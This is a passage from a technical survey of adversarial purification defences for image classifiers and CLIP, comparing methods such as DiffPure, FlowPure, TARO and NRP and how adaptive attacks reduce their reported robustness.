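where f is the classifier. In effect, the purifier attacks every class at once. Wu and colleagues found that the loss changes more gently around the true class, so they expected the true class to suffer least. The objective itself has no such preference. With two classes, the sum is the same for probabilities of 90% and 10% as for 10% and 90%, so the result depends on how the network responds to the pixels. Hedge Defense takes 20 steps from a random start and needs only the classifier's outputs and gradients, but Wu and colleagues' main tests used adversarially trained classifiers.

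Wu and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, but it ignored the random start. Croce and colleagues averaged over several starts and attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The next table compares their results with those for the earlier purifiers, with accuracies in percent. For Hedge Defense, an image counts as correct in the last column only if it was classified correctly under both kinds of attack.

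| Purifier and test | Classifier alone | With purifier, attack on classifier | With purifier, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, CIFAR-10 | 59.4 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| AID-Purifier, CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| AID-Purifier, CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| AID-Purifier, SVHN | 10.5 | 62.0 | 29.1 |
| Hedge Defense, strongest classifier | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Hedge Defense, middle classifier | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
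| Hedge Defense, weakest classifier | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.2 |

Every purifier appeared to help, usually by 3 to 9 points, when the attack targeted only the classifier. When the attack also targeted the purifier, no gain outside SVHN exceeded 0.2 points.

Ma and colleagues used the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is low when a prediction is confident. Confident predictions are usually right on clean images, but they found many that were wrong under attacks such as PGD. Their method, REAL, therefore purifies an image in two stages. It first raises the entropy to move the image back towards the decision boundary, then lowers it to reach a confident prediction, which may differ from the initial one.

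REAL still relies partly on an auxiliary task, because both stages also lower the auxiliary loss of the purifier it extends, usually SOAP. Without that loss, the entropy stages gave 23.54% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 and cut accuracy on clean images from 86% to 45%. With SOAP's label-consistency loss, the full method reached 62.43% under PGD, compared with 51.42% for SOAP alone. Accuracy on clean images fell by another 5 points, mostly when Ma and colleagues added a stopping rule. One of the rule's conditions lets purification end once the auxiliary loss is low and the predicted class has changed, which makes errors more likely on images that the classifier originally got right.

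The prior also describes how certain attacks behave, but an attacker can behave differently. PGD produces confident errors because it keeps raising the loss after the image is misclassified. Ma and colleagues found smaller entropy differences under Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, and no such pattern for adversarial patches, which can change part of an image by any amount. With patches covering half the image, the network scored 17.6% without a defence and 16.2% with REAL.

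Unlike most developers of add-on purifiers, Ma and colleagues used the attack with averaged gradients that had broken SOAP. Their results also amount to a second test of SOAP itself, and the first on its larger network:

| Defence, CIFAR-10 | Smaller network (%) | Larger network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 17.2 |
| SOAP | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| SOAP with REAL | 18.7 | 20.5 |

The 3.6% agrees with the 3.7% that Croce and colleagues measured, and the larger network did little better. The 18.7% and 20.5% are harder to trust. An undefended network should score close to zero, and in Ma and colleagues' main results the larger one scored 0% under 20-step PGD. It scored 17.2% after 1,000 steps of the new attack, so the attack was not working properly, and the true figures for REAL are probably lower. Ma and colleagues partly attribute REAL's resistance to the two entropy stages "making it harder for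 attackers to identify the gradient direction", which fairly describes an obfuscated gradient. REAL also took 3.03 seconds per image, compared with 0.69 for SOAP.

### Test-time defences for CLIP

Since 2025, much of the work on add-on defences has moved to CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's embedding (the list of numbers that the image encoder produces) with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so the user can choose any classes without further training. Retraining CLIP with an auxiliary task would take a lot of compute, and adversarial fine-tuning tends to reduce its accuracy on clean images, which makes a purifier that needs no training appealing.

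Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced what they describe as the first test-time defence for CLIP. They noticed that random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, as if the attack had trapped it. Their method, test-time counterattack (TTC), adds random noise of up to 4/255 and measures the relative shift

‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

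where f is the image encoder and n the noise. If the shift is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and leaves it with only the noise. Otherwise it takes two PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started. The final change is a weighted average over the starting noise and the two steps, with about 87% of the weight on the last.

TTC needs gradients through the image encoder and a threshold set on clean images, but no auxiliary network, labels or attacks. Its objective is vague as a result, because it only moves the image's embedding away from its starting point, and many directions away are wrong. Su and Balogh (2025) make this criticism in *ATAC*, and *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that under strong attacks the embedding can drift towards the text of a wrong class. *When CLIP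 Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) keeps the counterattack but guides it with several views of the image.

TTC scored low in tests by other groups. In Su and Balogh's comparison, which used ten-step PGD at 4/255 on 13 datasets, TTC averaged 19.74% and CLIP alone averaged 0.11%. *TTP* (2025), which optimises a border of padding around the image, reports an average of 6.8% for TTC under a stronger attack.

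*R-TPT* (2025) tunes the text prompt instead of purifying the image. It makes several altered copies of the image, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts the prompt to make these predictions more confident. Su and Balogh object that the model's predictions on attacked copies can be confident but wrong, as Ma and colleagues found with ordinary classifiers. In Su and Balogh's comparison, R-TPT averaged 33.05% but took about 250 times as long as CLIP alone, while TTC took about six times as long.

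Su and Balogh's own method, ATAC, corrects the embedding directly, without gradients. It makes one flipped copy of the image and four rotated copies, at 15 and 30 degrees in each direction, then compares their embeddings with the original's. If the five differences point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and adjusts its embedding by seven times the average difference.

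ATAC averaged 80.94% accuracy under attack, while undefended CLIP averages 62.57% on clean images. The contrast is greatest on Country211, where the task is to identify the country in which a photograph was taken. CLIP with ATAC classified about 16% of clean photographs correctly, and 66% of attacked ones. The extra information can hardly have come from the photographs. An untargeted attack (one that accepts any wrong class) uses the true label to push the embedding away from the right answer, so the direction of the push probably reveals that answer. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient-based attacks. They report that ATAC still outperforms other defences when they remove the flaw, but that both ATAC and TTC lose most of their robustness under adaptive attacks at 4/255.

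Later work addresses attacks of unknown size. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing defences for CLIP deteriorate sharply as attacks grow, because they apply a correction of fixed strength. The same difficulty arose in choosing SOAP's purification budget. *ReACT-CLIP* instead sets the strength from each image's response, using a rule calibrated once. *T-VSS* (2026) learns a separate correction to each image's visual features.

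*Backdoor as Probe* (2026), whose own method needs 1,000 attacked ImageNet images, compares seven earlier defences against small attacks of 1/255. Anti-adversaries raise CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under these attacks from 1.1% to 78.5%, while Hedge Defense reaches 40.5%. Yet as Xing and colleagues describe it, the CLIP version of anti-adversaries only moves an image closer to the text it already matches best, which should not correct a wrong answer. The increase must come from something else, perhaps steps so large that they overshoot into a different class, or flat gradients in the purifier that stalled the attack.

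## What is gained by replacing the auxiliary task with a generative model?

Generative purifiers such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a model of the data instead of an auxiliary task, so the classifier needs no extra training. Since 2021, most generative purifiers have used score or diffusion models, which work much better on photographs.

Replacing the auxiliary task with a generative model has improved robustness. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores about 0% under attack. Several generative purifiers have raised this to between 34% and 43% when the attack targeted the complete defence, compared with less than 4% for SOAP. Adversarial training still does better, though, and many newer generative purifiers again depend on the classifier.

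### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses such a model in two stages. It first adds noise to the possibly attacked image x₀:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the step t increases, so later steps keep less of the image and add more noise. A diffusion model starts from pure noise to generate a new image, but DiffPure stops adding noise at an early step t*, while most of the input image is still there.

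A network ε_θ then estimates the noise, and the purifier removes a little of it at each step:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ] + σ_t · z

Here α_t is the factor for a single step, ᾱ_t is the product of these factors up to step t, and z is fresh random noise of size σ_t. This is the standard form of the step. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) prints it without the square root in the fraction, apparently by mistake.

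A score model estimates the score s(y), which is the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image y and so points towards more probable images. The best estimate of the clean image is y + σ²·s(y), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If a noisy pixel has a brightness of 140, σ is 40 and the score at that pixel is −0.02, the estimate is 140 − 1,600 × 0.02 = 108.

Suppose an attacker has raised a pixel's brightness from 100 to 108, and the purifier adds noise until ᾱ_t is 0.9. The clean pixel would then have a mean of 101.4 and the attacked one a mean of 109.0, both with a standard deviation of about 40, so nobody could tell from this pixel alone whether there had been an attack.

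Across the whole image, the attacker has shifted all 3,072 values in a coordinated pattern. After scaling, the pattern's Euclidean length is about 420, while the noise along any single direction still has a standard deviation of only 40. The noise therefore doesn't mask the attack, and the purifier succeeds only if the denoising network removes the pattern along with the noise. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, make the same point about the usual justification for diffusion purifiers. Adding enough noise does make attacked and clean images indistinguishable, but it also destroys much of the picture's content.

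Collaert and colleagues measured this trade-off for DiffPure with a Wide-ResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10. They attacked the classifier alone with PGD and the complete defence with DiffHammer, a 2024 attack designed for diffusion purifiers. All attacks had a budget of 8/255. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

| Noise step t* | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | DiffHammer on the complete defence |
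|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 95.81 | 0.04 | – |
| 50 | 93.51 | 91.09 | 17.83 |
| 80 | 91.61 | 90.42 | 35.25 |
| 100 | 89.97 | 89.00 | 39.74 |
| 130 | 86.95 | 86.46 | 41.76 |
| 150 | 85.14 | 84.72 | 41.74 |

Going from step 50 to step 100 lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.5 points and raises accuracy under DiffHammer by 22 points. Going on to step 150 lowers clean accuracy by almost 5 more points and raises accuracy under DiffHammer by only 2. A developer who relied on the PGD results would choose step 50, the least secure setting in the table, because those results are best there.

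The trade-off is worse when the classes are harder to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, DiffPure at step 100 lowered accuracy on clean images from 81% to 62%, and accuracy under the DiffHammer attack was only 16%. The purifier also depends on its training data. Collaert and colleagues trained separate generative models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and note that the lack of public pretrained flow models limits tests of their method on larger datasets.

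### The first claims and their re-evaluation

Yoon, Hwang and Lee proposed one of the first score-based purifiers in 2021. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and takes ten steps along the score. It does this ten times for each image and averages the classifier's probabilities. They reported 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their strongest attack was PGD with BPDA and gradients averaged over the random noise.

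BPDA was unnecessary here and weakened the attack. Croce and colleagues point out that this purifier consists only of forward passes through networks, so an attacker can compute its actual gradient. They ran ten steps of Auto-PGD on the complete defence, averaging each gradient over 200 random runs, and measured 33.7% accuracy under attack on 1,000 images, compared with 0.0% for the classifier alone. This was the largest improvement over a static model among the nine defences they tested, but the defence made classification take 176 times as long.

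DiffPure has a similar history. Lee and Kim re-evaluated diffusion purifiers in 2023. According to *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026), this line of work showed that robustness is overestimated when attacks don't follow the gradient through the purifier or don't account for its randomness. In *TARO*'s own tables, DiffPure scores 81.40% under BPDA and 51.25% under PGD with averaged gradients.

Following a gradient through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Lee and Kim therefore had the attacker use a surrogate that covers the same range of noise in fewer, longer steps, and then tested the resulting images on the real defence. Collaert and colleagues used this method with five steps for the attacker and ten for DiffPure. DiffPure's accuracy was 71.74% under BPDA and 40.64% under DiffHammer, which uses exact gradients of the surrogate. BPDA therefore overestimated DiffPure's robustness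 by about 31 points.

In one table, Huang and colleagues list robust accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget as 4.56% for SOAP, 37.65% for Yoon and colleagues' purifier and 42.20% for DiffPure. SOAP had a smaller classifier, but that can hardly explain so large a difference. The generative model repairs many images that the auxiliary task could not. Adversarially trained classifiers do better still. Wesego and Rooshenas list three Wide-ResNet-28-10 models with 65% to 66% robust accuracy and about 88% accuracy on clean images, and these need no extra computation at test time.

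### How much of the protection is randomness?

A diffusion purifier draws new noise each time, so the classifier may get the same image right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Collaert and colleagues submitted every image ten times. They reported the average accuracy and what they call the worst case, the share of images that the classifier got right all ten times.

Under DiffHammer, DiffPure's average accuracy was 40.64% and its worst-case accuracy was 17.70%. On clean images, they were 89.99% and 73.69%, so about a quarter of ordinary images were misclassified at least once in ten attempts. The average is relevant if an attacker has a single attempt, but the worst case matters more for something like a face-recognition lock, where an attacker can keep trying.

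DiffPure's accuracy can't be due to luck alone. If every attacked image had the same 41% chance of being classified correctly on each attempt, almost none would be classified correctly ten times in a row. Yet 17.70% were, so many of those images must have had a chance close to 100%.

Another way to examine the role of randomness is to tell the attacker which random numbers the purifier will use, as Liu and colleagues did in 2025. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) reports that robust accuracy in this test was 16.8% for the usual form of DiffPure and 4.98% for the DDIM form, whose denoising steps add no fresh noise. Few real attackers would know the random numbers, but the results suggest that much of DiffPure's protection comes from hiding them rather than from removing attacks.

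FlowPure itself comes in a random and a deterministic version. It uses flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity that carries images of one kind to images of another. During training, the network receives a point on the straight line between a starting image x₀ and a target x₁,

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁

and learns to predict the difference x₁ − x₀. To purify an image, FlowPure follows the predicted velocity in ten short steps.

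In the deterministic version, x₀ is an attacked image and x₁ is its clean original, so the flow learns to undo attacks directly. In the random version, x₀ is pure noise. The purifier mixes 85% of the input with 15% noise, follows the flow from there, and adds more noise along the way.

The deterministic version, trained on PGD attacks, had 92.23% accuracy under PGD when the attacker ignored the defence, and 96.00% on clean images, slightly better than the classifier alone. Under DiffHammer, its accuracy fell to 1.17%, while the random version had 43.12% on average and 21.87% in the worst case. Collaert and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness, but the two versions were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness.

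They conclude that no purifier they tested is practical against an attacker with full access, and argue for more attention to attackers who don't know about the purifier. Such attackers are common, and a developer worried only about them could reasonably prefer the deterministic version. The protection would then last only until attackers learned about the purifier, or until someone published an attack that works without that knowledge.

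### How training brings the classifier back

DiffPure's diffusion model never uses the classifier, so a developer can change the classifier and keep the purifier. Attempts to improve on DiffPure have often given up this independence.

The deterministic FlowPure has to be trained on attacks, which Collaert and colleagues compute against the classifier it will protect. Its accuracy also depends on the kind of attack it faces. On CIFAR-10, the version trained on PGD had 92.07% accuracy under Auto-PGD with an ℓ∞ limit, but only 16.40% with an ℓ2 limit. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy with the ℓ2 limit was 4.47%. The attacker ignored the purifier in all these tests. The random version, which is trained without attacks, scored about 89% in both CIFAR-10 tests.

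ADBM, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a diffusion model to remove an attack together with the noise. It starts from an existing diffusion model and fine-tunes it on images of the form

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε + c_t · ε_a

where ε_a is an attack, T is the last noising step, and

c_t = ᾱ_T(1 − ᾱ_t) / (√ᾱ_t(1 − ᾱ_T))

If ᾱ_T is 0.9, the attack has about 95% of its strength at the start of denoising, 46% when ᾱ_t reaches 0.95, and none at the end. The model therefore learns a path from a noisy attacked image to a clean one. The developer computes the perturbation ε_a by running PGD on the purifier and a particular classifier, which also requires class labels.

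Test results conflict on whether this helps. Hoang and colleagues quote Li and colleagues' own results as 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure. Collaert and colleagues, who fine-tuned ADBM themselves, measured 32.35% for ADBM and 40.64% for DiffPure under DiffHammer. They ran ADBM with five denoising steps that add no fresh noise and DiffPure with ten steps that add fresh noise, so the sampler may account for part of the difference.

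Huang and colleagues apply the same mixture to a compressed form of the image and train a model that can denoise it in very few steps. Their purifier, DBLP, takes about 0.2 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, they report 58.4% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack and 94.8% on clean images. Training DBLP also involves attacking a particular classifier, using the true labels.

Guidance steers the denoising itself. GDMP, from 2022, adds a term that keeps the purified image similar to the input. In Collaert and colleagues' tests, this raised accuracy on clean images to 92.41%, compared with 89.99% for DiffPure. But accuracy under DiffHammer fell to 33.78%, perhaps because staying close to an attacked image preserves some of the attack. Other methods use a classifier as the guide, though Huang and colleagues object that auxiliary classifiers often make a purifier generalise less well.

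### Searching for a likely image

Some generative purifiers go back to SOAP's procedure of adjusting the pixels to lower a loss, but take the loss from a generative model. In PurSAMERE, Hoang and colleagues add noise to the image, let a score model estimate it, and measure the error that remains:

R(x; σ) = E ‖ξ + σ · s(x + σξ; σ)‖²

Here ξ is the random noise and σ its size. For small σ and an image with d values, they show that

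R(x; σ) ≈ d + σ²‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² · tr(∇s(x))

The first term is constant. The second is smallest where the score is zero, which is true at peaks of the probability density but also at its low points and saddles. The last term measures curvature and is negative at a peak, so it steers the search towards peaks. Hoang and colleagues also minimise the highest value of R in a neighbourhood of each image, instead of R at the image itself, to keep the search out of narrow dips caused by errors in the score model.

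Under strong assumptions, the search provably ends close to a peak in probability density, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the peak belongs to the correct class. Photographs of cats and dogs have separate peaks, and an attacker may be able to alter a photograph of a cat so that the search leads to a dog.

PurSAMERE uses the same noise every time, and Hoang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows it, so its robust accuracy doesn't depend on hidden randomness. Raising the limit on how far the purifier could move an image from a Euclidean distance of 2 to 3 lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.18% to 85.68%, but raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 48.17% to 69.08%. Accuracy was still 67.9% under a 200-step attack on 1,000 images.

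Those attacks used the identity version of BPDA, which can be weak against a purifier that takes many steps, and PurSAMERE takes 232. Using 200 attack steps instead of 20 does not improve BPDA's approximation of the gradient. DiffPure's accuracy was 71.74% under BPDA but 31 points lower under an attack that used the exact gradient, so PurSAMERE's 67.9% may also fall under such an attack.

PurSAMERE's comparison with other purifiers is also doubtful. Hoang and colleagues list DiffPure at 42.2% and describe the attack as BPDA with averaged gradients. Collaert and colleagues measured 71.74% under such an attack, and Wesego and Rooshenas list 81.40%. The 42.2% probably comes from an attack that followed the real gradient, which PurSAMERE has not been tested against.

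PurSAMERE also changes the classifier. Hoang and colleagues purify the training images and train the classifier on both the originals and the purified copies, with equal weight. They don't test an ordinary classifier behind the same purifier, so their results can't show how much of the robustness comes from retraining. The purifier doesn't depend on the classifier, so the purified images can be reused, but each new classifier still needs training on them. Someone who can only use a model through a paid web service can't do that training.

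*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses either a masked autoencoder, as DRAM does, or a diffusion model that also fills in hidden patches. Both networks assign attention weights, which determine how much each visible patch contributes to a hidden one. Dou and colleagues find that attacks shift weight toward distant and dissimilar patches, and their purifier adjusts the image to reduce this shift.

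Dou and colleagues support this with a lower bound on the autoencoder's reconstruction loss under attack. The bound rises with the change in the attention weights, so an attack that changes them greatly must cause a large loss. The bound doesn't rule out an attack that fools the classifier while barely changing the weights, a gap that SOAP's reasoning also had. They also offer a stronger version whose purifier is fine-tuned with a classification loss, which makes the purifier depend on the downstream task again.

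### When the purifier contains an optimisation

To get an exact gradient through a purifier that searches for an image, an attacker has to combine the derivatives of all its steps. If each step moves the image z a distance η down the gradient of a loss L, the derivative of one step is

I − η · ∇²L(z)

where I is the identity and ∇²L measures the curvature of the loss. Wesego and Rooshenas explain how easily a test can lose the second term. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, by default treats the gradient inside the purifier as a constant. The derivative of each step is then just the identity, and the attack turns into BPDA without anyone having chosen it.

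Suppose η times the curvature is −0.1, as it might be on a ridge between two low regions of the loss. Each step then multiplies a small change in the input by 1.1, and 20 steps multiply it by about 6.7. A test that leaves out the curvature would put this multiplier at 1. Such a test is least accurate where a small change in the input decides which way the purifier moves it, and an attacker would want to find these places.

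The two versions of CLIPure, a 2025 purifier that works on CLIP's embeddings, had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% on CIFAR-10. Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing derivatives, reran AutoAttack and measured 0.0% for both.

Their own method, TARO, combines a diffusion model's estimates at two noise levels. The estimate from the noisier copy, u_c, has less of the attack in it but also less detail. The estimate from the less noisy copy, u_f, keeps more of both. At each step, TARO moves the image towards

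u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

If the two estimates for a pixel are 100 and 110 and γ is 1.4, the target is 114. A γ above 1 puts the target beyond the more detailed estimate. In the main experiments TARO takes 20 such steps, and the classifier has only ordinary training.

Wesego and Rooshenas report that the two-level version reaches 88.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 93.41% accuracy on clean images. The attack targeted the complete defence and averaged over 20 random runs, but it used a single step to approximate the gradient through the search. When they computed the gradient through the full search, using AutoAttack on 128 images, robust accuracy was 71.09%.

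Two results suggest that even this attack was too weak. First, Score-Opt, an earlier purifier in the same tables, scores 64.96% under the approximate attack and 74.22% under the supposedly stronger one. The small sample may explain some of this gap, since 128 images leave a standard error of about 4 points. Second, TARO did much worse against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5, at 69.21%, than against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. The ℓ2 attacks are usually easier to resist, and every other purifier tested against both did better against them. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that TARO's estimates correct smooth, widely spread changes less well, but the ℓ∞ attack may simply have missed many errors.

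With an added loss that makes the two estimates agree, TARO scored 87.82% under ℓ∞ and 89.05% under ℓ2 with the same γ, both under the approximate attack. A further version adds a perturbation model trained on generated attacks, which the purifier uses to check whether the difference between the input and the purified image resembles an attack. This version scored 87.50% under the full attack, only 3.5 points below its accuracy on clean images. If that figure is reliable, it is far above any adversarial training result in these comparisons. However, it comes from one small test by the method's developers, and the perturbation model makes the defence depend on known attacks.

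Wesego and Rooshenas also tried DiffBreak, a 2025 attack that makes smooth changes and limits how visible they are, rather than limiting each pixel's change to 8/255. It reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, while TARO with the perturbation model kept 90.10% accuracy on batches of 64 images. The generative model seems useful for ordinary image damage. With a larger classifier, TARO raised accuracy on images with random noise from 45.6% to 92.0%, though it lowered accuracy on brightened images from 93.8% to 91.3%.

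### Robustness, time and retraining compared

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in percent. The developers of each method ran the attack themselves, except for Yoon and colleagues' purifier, DiffPure and CLIPure. Every attack targeted the complete defence in some form.

| Purifier | Who ran the attack | Gradient through the purifier | Treatment of randomness | No attack | Under attack |
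|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Croce and colleagues | Exact | Gradients averaged over 200 runs | – | 33.7 |
| DiffPure | Collaert and colleagues | Exact, on a shorter surrogate | Accuracy averaged over 10 runs | 89.99 | 40.64 |
| FlowPure, random | Collaert and colleagues | Exact, on a shorter surrogate | Accuracy averaged over 10 runs | 89.60 | 43.12 |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | Collaert and colleagues | Exact, on a shorter surrogate | None present | 96.00 | 1.17 |
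| PurSAMERE | Hoang and colleagues | Replaced by the identity | Noise fixed and known to the attacker | 84.6 | 67.9 |
| TARO | Wesego and Rooshenas | Full search | Gradients averaged over runs | 90.62 | 71.09 |
| TARO with perturbation model | Wesego and Rooshenas | Full search | Gradients averaged over runs | 91.01 | 87.50 |
| CLIPure | Wesego and Rooshenas | Full search | – | – | 0.0 |

The higher figures for PurSAMERE and TARO don't show that these purifiers are better than DiffPure, because none of these comparisons used the same attack on all three. The comparison closest to a fair one is between DiffPure and the random FlowPure, which were tested with the same attack, classifier and images. FlowPure scored 2.5 points higher, and each had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

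All of these generative purifiers are slow. Collaert and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds for a batch of 64 images without a purifier, 1.33 with DiffPure, 1.20 with FlowPure and 0.67 with ADBM. Wesego and Rooshenas report 1.38 seconds for 128 images with five steps of TARO, but their main experiments use 20 steps and average the defence over 20 runs. If time grows in proportion to both, that comes to nearly a second per image. Hoang and colleagues report no time for PurSAMERE, but its settings imply 1,856 forward and backward passes through the score model for each image, compared with 110 for SOAP through a much smaller network.

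The methods differ most in what a developer has to do when the classifier changes:

| Purifier | What a new classifier requires |
|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, DiffPure, random FlowPure, TARO | No training, if the images are of the same kind |
| ADBM, DBLP, FlowPure trained on PGD | New attacks and further training of the purifier, to follow the original procedure |
| TARO with perturbation model | Possibly new attacks for the perturbation model |
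| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned version | Fine-tuning of the purifier with the new classification loss |
| PurSAMERE | Training of the classifier on purified images |

Unlike SOAP, the purifiers in the first row are independent of the classifier. Their developers still have to choose a noise level, and the best choice depends on the size of the attack, as SOAP's purification budget did. Wesego and Rooshenas used different noise ranges for TARO against different attacks, starting from 0.25 for PGD and 0.5 for BPDA. In practice, a defender would have to choose one range before knowing the attack.

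## Can one purifier protect models that do different tasks?

A diffusion purifier can serve a new classifier without further training, but the robustness figures for DiffPure and its successors were measured on classification. A self-driving car may also use a detector, which draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model. A single purifier for all these models would be convenient, but it is harder to build because it must remove noise without information about which details each model needs.

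In the linear illustration, the purifier set v·x to zero for every image. If a second task's label depends on whether v·x is +0.1 or −0.1, that purifier removes the attack but also the information needed to predict the label.

JPEG compression, which some developers use as a simple purifier, shows the same conflict on real images. Strong compression removes detail that matters much more for locating an object than for naming it. Naseer, Khan and colleagues tested this on unattacked images in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Strong compression lowered a classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 94.1%. It lowered a detector's mean average precision, which measures both how many objects the detector finds and how many of its detections are right, from 59.9 to 39.7.

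Purifiers guided by agreement between altered copies of an image have a similar problem. *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* (Bhardwaj, 2023) explains that training on altered copies teaches a network to ignore the alterations, which hurts later tasks that depend on the altered features. For example, a network that ignores colour changes is poorly suited to telling ripe fruit from unripe.

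"Task-agnostic" can mean that the same purifier is attached to every model, or only that the same method is used to make a new purifier for each. Naseer and colleagues train one purifier and use it unchanged. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses each model's own features, so its procedure has to be set up again for each model. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains no purifier and rebuilds each image separately.

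| Purifier | What the developer reuses for a new task | What the developer changes | Tasks tested under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Representation Purifier (Naseer and colleagues) | The trained purifier | Nothing | Classification, detection, instance segmentation |
| Equivariance restoration (Mao and colleagues) | The procedure | The features it uses and the purification budget | Classification, semantic segmentation, instance segmentation |
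| Tensor Network Purification (Lin and colleagues) | The procedure and its settings | Nothing | Classification |

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, while instance segmentation outlines each object separately. The developers ran all the tests of these three purifiers, and no independent adaptive evaluation seems to exist for any of them.

### A purifier trained to undo distorted features

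The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) is a network that cleans an image in a single pass. To train it, Naseer and colleagues needed attacks that were not specific to one task. They used a fixed network F, a VGG-16 model already trained on ImageNet, and looked for changes that distort its internal features as much as possible:

max over x′ of d(F(x), F(x′)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a clean image, F(x) is the output of one of VGG's middle layers, and d measures the distance between two sets of features. The attack starts by adding random noise to x, because the distance has no useful gradient when the clean and perturbed images are identical. It then takes signed gradient steps, as PGD does. It uses no class labels or task loss.

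This works as a general attack only if different models rely on similar features, and there is good evidence that they do. With a budget of 16/255, the attack lowered the detection score of Mask R-CNN, which detects and outlines objects, from 59.5 to 9.7. It also lowered the share of pixels that SegNet, a segmentation model, classified correctly from 79.7% to 32.6%. Naseer and colleagues chose a middle layer because early layers respond to simple patterns and late ones are too specific to VGG's classes.

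The purifier P learns to turn each attacked image x′ back into x by minimising three losses together:

L_feat + 0.01 · L_img + 0.005 · L_adv

L_feat is the average difference between the features of x and those of P(x′). L_img measures the difference between the pixels of the two images. L_adv comes from a second network trained to distinguish purified images from originals, and it pushes the purifier to restore realistic texture. Without L_feat, training didn't converge to a useful purifier.

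Naseer and colleagues trained the purifier on 25,000 unlabelled photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO. They report that this took 28 hours on four graphics processors, while adversarial training of one large ImageNet classifier took 52 hours on 128. The purifier still depends on labels indirectly, because VGG learned its features by classifying labelled photographs. NRP therefore preserves the details that affect a middle layer of a classifier, and it helps other tasks to the extent that they need the same details.

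The main test across tasks used attacks from a network trained separately to fool other classifiers, so the attacks were not tailored to the purifier. They changed inputs by up to 16/255. The table gives accuracy in percent for classification and mean average precision for the other tasks.

| Task and model | No attack, no purifier | No attack, purified | Attack, no purifier | Attack, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
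| Classification, adversarially trained Inception-ResNet | 97.8 | 95.6 | 30.9 | 96.0 |
| Detection, Mask R-CNN | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Instance segmentation, Mask R-CNN | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

The same purifier helped with all three tasks, which is the clearest evidence that one purifier can be useful for more than classification. Purifying clean images lowered scores by 5.5 points on each of the two tasks that depend on location, compared with 2.2 points on classification. But both of those tasks used Mask R-CNN on MS-COCO, which also supplied the purifier's training images. Naseer and colleagues give no purified results for SegNet.

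The classifier's accuracy was slightly higher on purified adversarial images than on purified clean ones, so this attack had no effect after purification. The test shows that NRP removes changes of this kind, but it gives little indication of how well an attack designed to defeat NRP would work.

Naseer and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how they trained the purifier but doesn't have its weights. This attacker trains a copy, attaches it to a classifier and attacks the pair with ten steps of BPDA. The resulting images fooled six other classifiers protected by NRP 16% to 30% of the time, compared with 48% to 78% for ordinary transfer attacks on the same classifiers without NRP.

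Training the copy seems to have barely helped the attacker. On the classifier in the table, attacks using the two copies that Naseer and colleagues tried succeeded 16.1% and 18.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for an attack that ignored the purifier. An attack computed on several classifiers at once also ignored the purifier, but succeeded 31.9% of the time. The copies may have approximated the real purifier poorly, or ten steps may have been too few. BPDA was also an odd choice, since the purifier is an ordinary network whose exact gradient an attacker can compute.

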